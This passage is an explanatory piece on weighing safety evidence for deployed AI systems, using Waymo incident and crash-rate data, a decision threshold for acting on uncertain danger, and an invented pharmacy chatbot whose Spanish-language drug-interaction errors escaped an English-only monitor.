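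An incident that recurs after a fix can reopen the question of whether the fix worked without settling it. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that federal regulators began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's software update had failed to fix its cars' school-bus violations, most of which had come after the update. The later violations prove that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. If the update halved the violation rate per stopped bus but the cars then met three times as many stopped buses as before, there would be 1.5 violations after the update for every one before it, so 60% of the total would still come afterwards (1.5 ÷ 2.5).

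A company needs many more observations to show that a fix works than to show that it was needed. According to Potter, before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" meant entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any to show this with 95% confidence. It could collect some of this evidence at little risk, because it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

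Either kind of evidence is useful only if somebody can act on it. Abraham and colleagues compare driverless cars with deepfakes. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its driverless operations. Nobody could do the same for deepfake tools, because thousands of people had already copied them. Their estimate of deepfake risk fell clearly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after broad government measures from 2022 to 2024. The timing does not prove that TikTok's policy caused the fall, but it suggests looking for a company that controls a bottleneck when nobody can recall the technology itself.

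### What developers and regulators can each find out

An incident list leaves out successes, but a developer can look them up. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of 22% if Waymo's cars had met 50 closures, but only 0.022% if they had met 50,000. Waymo should be able to estimate how many closures they met from the cars' records. It could also test corrected software on recordings of every one of those closures, and on ordinary stretches of road to see whether it now brakes for closures that don't exist.

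A chatbot developer can find every conversation that resembles a reported failure, rerun a sample on the old and new models, and check whether one group of users accounts for most of the failures. It should do this before announcing a cause, because the first explanation is often the most convenient one.

Regulators usually see less of any one system than the company running it does, but they can compare companies. If cars from three companies drive into the same closed road, the road signs may be at fault. If only one company's cars do, its software is more likely the cause. A regulator can also notice when a company reports far fewer minor incidents per mile than its rivals, and audit that company's records to find out why.

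These comparisons need exposure data, which regulators often fail to collect. IIHS reviewed crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It attributed 89 of them to Waymo, 50 to Cruise, 10 to Zoox and 10 to other companies. Ranking the companies by count would make Waymo look the most dangerous because it leaves out how far their cars drove. Waymo's driverless operation accounted for 64 of its crashes over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million. Zoox's crash rate would be the same if its cars had driven nearly 8 million miles, and higher if they had driven less.

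Nobody outside Zoox can tell which is true, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as the number of cars grows. Regulators could fix much of this by requiring each company to report its miles in the same form as its crashes. For chatbots, the equivalent of miles would be the number of conversations in which a given harm could have occurred.

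### The cost of false alarms and delay

Acting on a false alarm can hurt people too. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and the company estimates that they have about thirteen fewer injury crashes each week than human drivers would. If a regulator had withdrawn the whole service for four weeks over a problem confined to freeways, and human drivers had made the same trips, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes. The true number would probably have been lower, since some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home. But there would still have been extra crashes, and nobody would have filed an incident report attributing them to the withdrawal.

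Delay also carries risk. The three incidents on 9 November happened between the Route 101 incursion and California's restriction. Nobody was hurt, though that may have been luck.

An evaluator can weigh the two costs explicitly. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *D* the cost of failing to act on a real danger. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. It is therefore better to act when:

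*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *D*)

With invented costs, the threshold varies greatly between responses:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of missing a real danger | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one use for a week | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Withdraw the whole product | 60 | 40 | 60% |

In the Bayesian example, the probability of danger was 87% if the three sources were independent and 43% if they all repeated one story. Either figure would justify suspending one use, but only the higher one would justify withdrawing the product. A regulator could therefore suspend the use immediately and spend the week tracing where the stories came from.

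A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a regulator imposed suspensions at a probability of exactly 5%, nineteen in twenty would be unnecessary. Long suspensions would give companies a strong reason to report less, so each suspension should have a review date and a stated condition for ending it. California's suspension has a condition but no published timetable.

### One judgment from start to finish

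Tern is an invented assistant that answers questions for customers of a pharmacy chain. The chain replaced version 3 with version 4 at the start of last quarter, and its safety lead has to decide whether to keep version 4, restrict it or withdraw it. The safety lead needs to know how often version 4 wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, compared with version 3. Customers asked about taking medicines together in 2 million conversations last quarter, 94% of them in English and 6% in Spanish.

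The three sources disagree:

| Source | First impression |
|---|---|
| Monitoring statistic | Wrong reassurances fell from 40 to 25 per 100,000 conversations, so version 4 is safer |
| Incident reports | Reports rose from 8 to 30 a quarter, so version 4 is more dangerous |
| Audit by pharmacists | No errors in 400 random English conversations, but six in 400 random Spanish ones |

The safety lead starts with the 30 reports. Eighteen concern one customer, whose story aired on television, so there are only 13 separate cases. Conversations also increased by half, which alone would raise 8 cases to about 12. The count is therefore weak evidence that Tern got worse overall. But seven of the 13 cases were in Spanish, about nine times as many as expected from Spanish speakers' share of use.

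The chain had corrected the monitoring statistic for the classifier's errors, but had measured those errors only on English conversations. The fall in the statistic is probably real for English, but the classifier may miss nearly everything in Spanish.

The audit supports that explanation. Six errors in 400 conversations is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. At that rate, last quarter's 120,000 Spanish conversations would have included about 1,800 wrong reassurances, compared with about 500 in English. Spanish speakers would then account for nearly four-fifths of the errors, though they had only 6% of the conversations.

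To find out whether version 4 is responsible, engineers put the same 400 Spanish questions to version 3. Version 3 makes only one error, which version 4 also makes, along with five others. If the two versions were equally reliable, all five differences would count against version 4 only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

The safety lead then writes:

> Version 4 gives Spanish-speaking customers dangerous advice about combining medicines in roughly 1.5% of the conversations where they ask. We have high confidence that the problem is serious, because even the low end of our range is about 660 cases last quarter. We have moderate confidence that version 4 caused most of it. In English, version 4 is probably safer than version 3. We cannot estimate how many customers took the medicines together or became ill. From today, pharmacists will answer these questions in Spanish. We are acting now because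 a delay could lead to a death, while an unnecessary restriction would make some customers wait longer. Version 4 will stay in use in English, because withdrawing it would probably expose English speakers to more errors. We are contacting the customers in the six conversations now and searching the rest of the quarter's Spanish conversations for others. We will let Tern answer these questions in Spanish again if a corrected version makes no such error in 3,000 new test conversations. We will extend the restriction to English if pharmacists find four or more errors in a random 3,000 English conversations, which would happen less than 1% of the time if our current estimate is right. If any customer suffers serious harm after following advice that this restriction would not have stopped, we will suspend all of Tern's answers about combining medicines that day and investigate. We will review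 this decision in 30 days.
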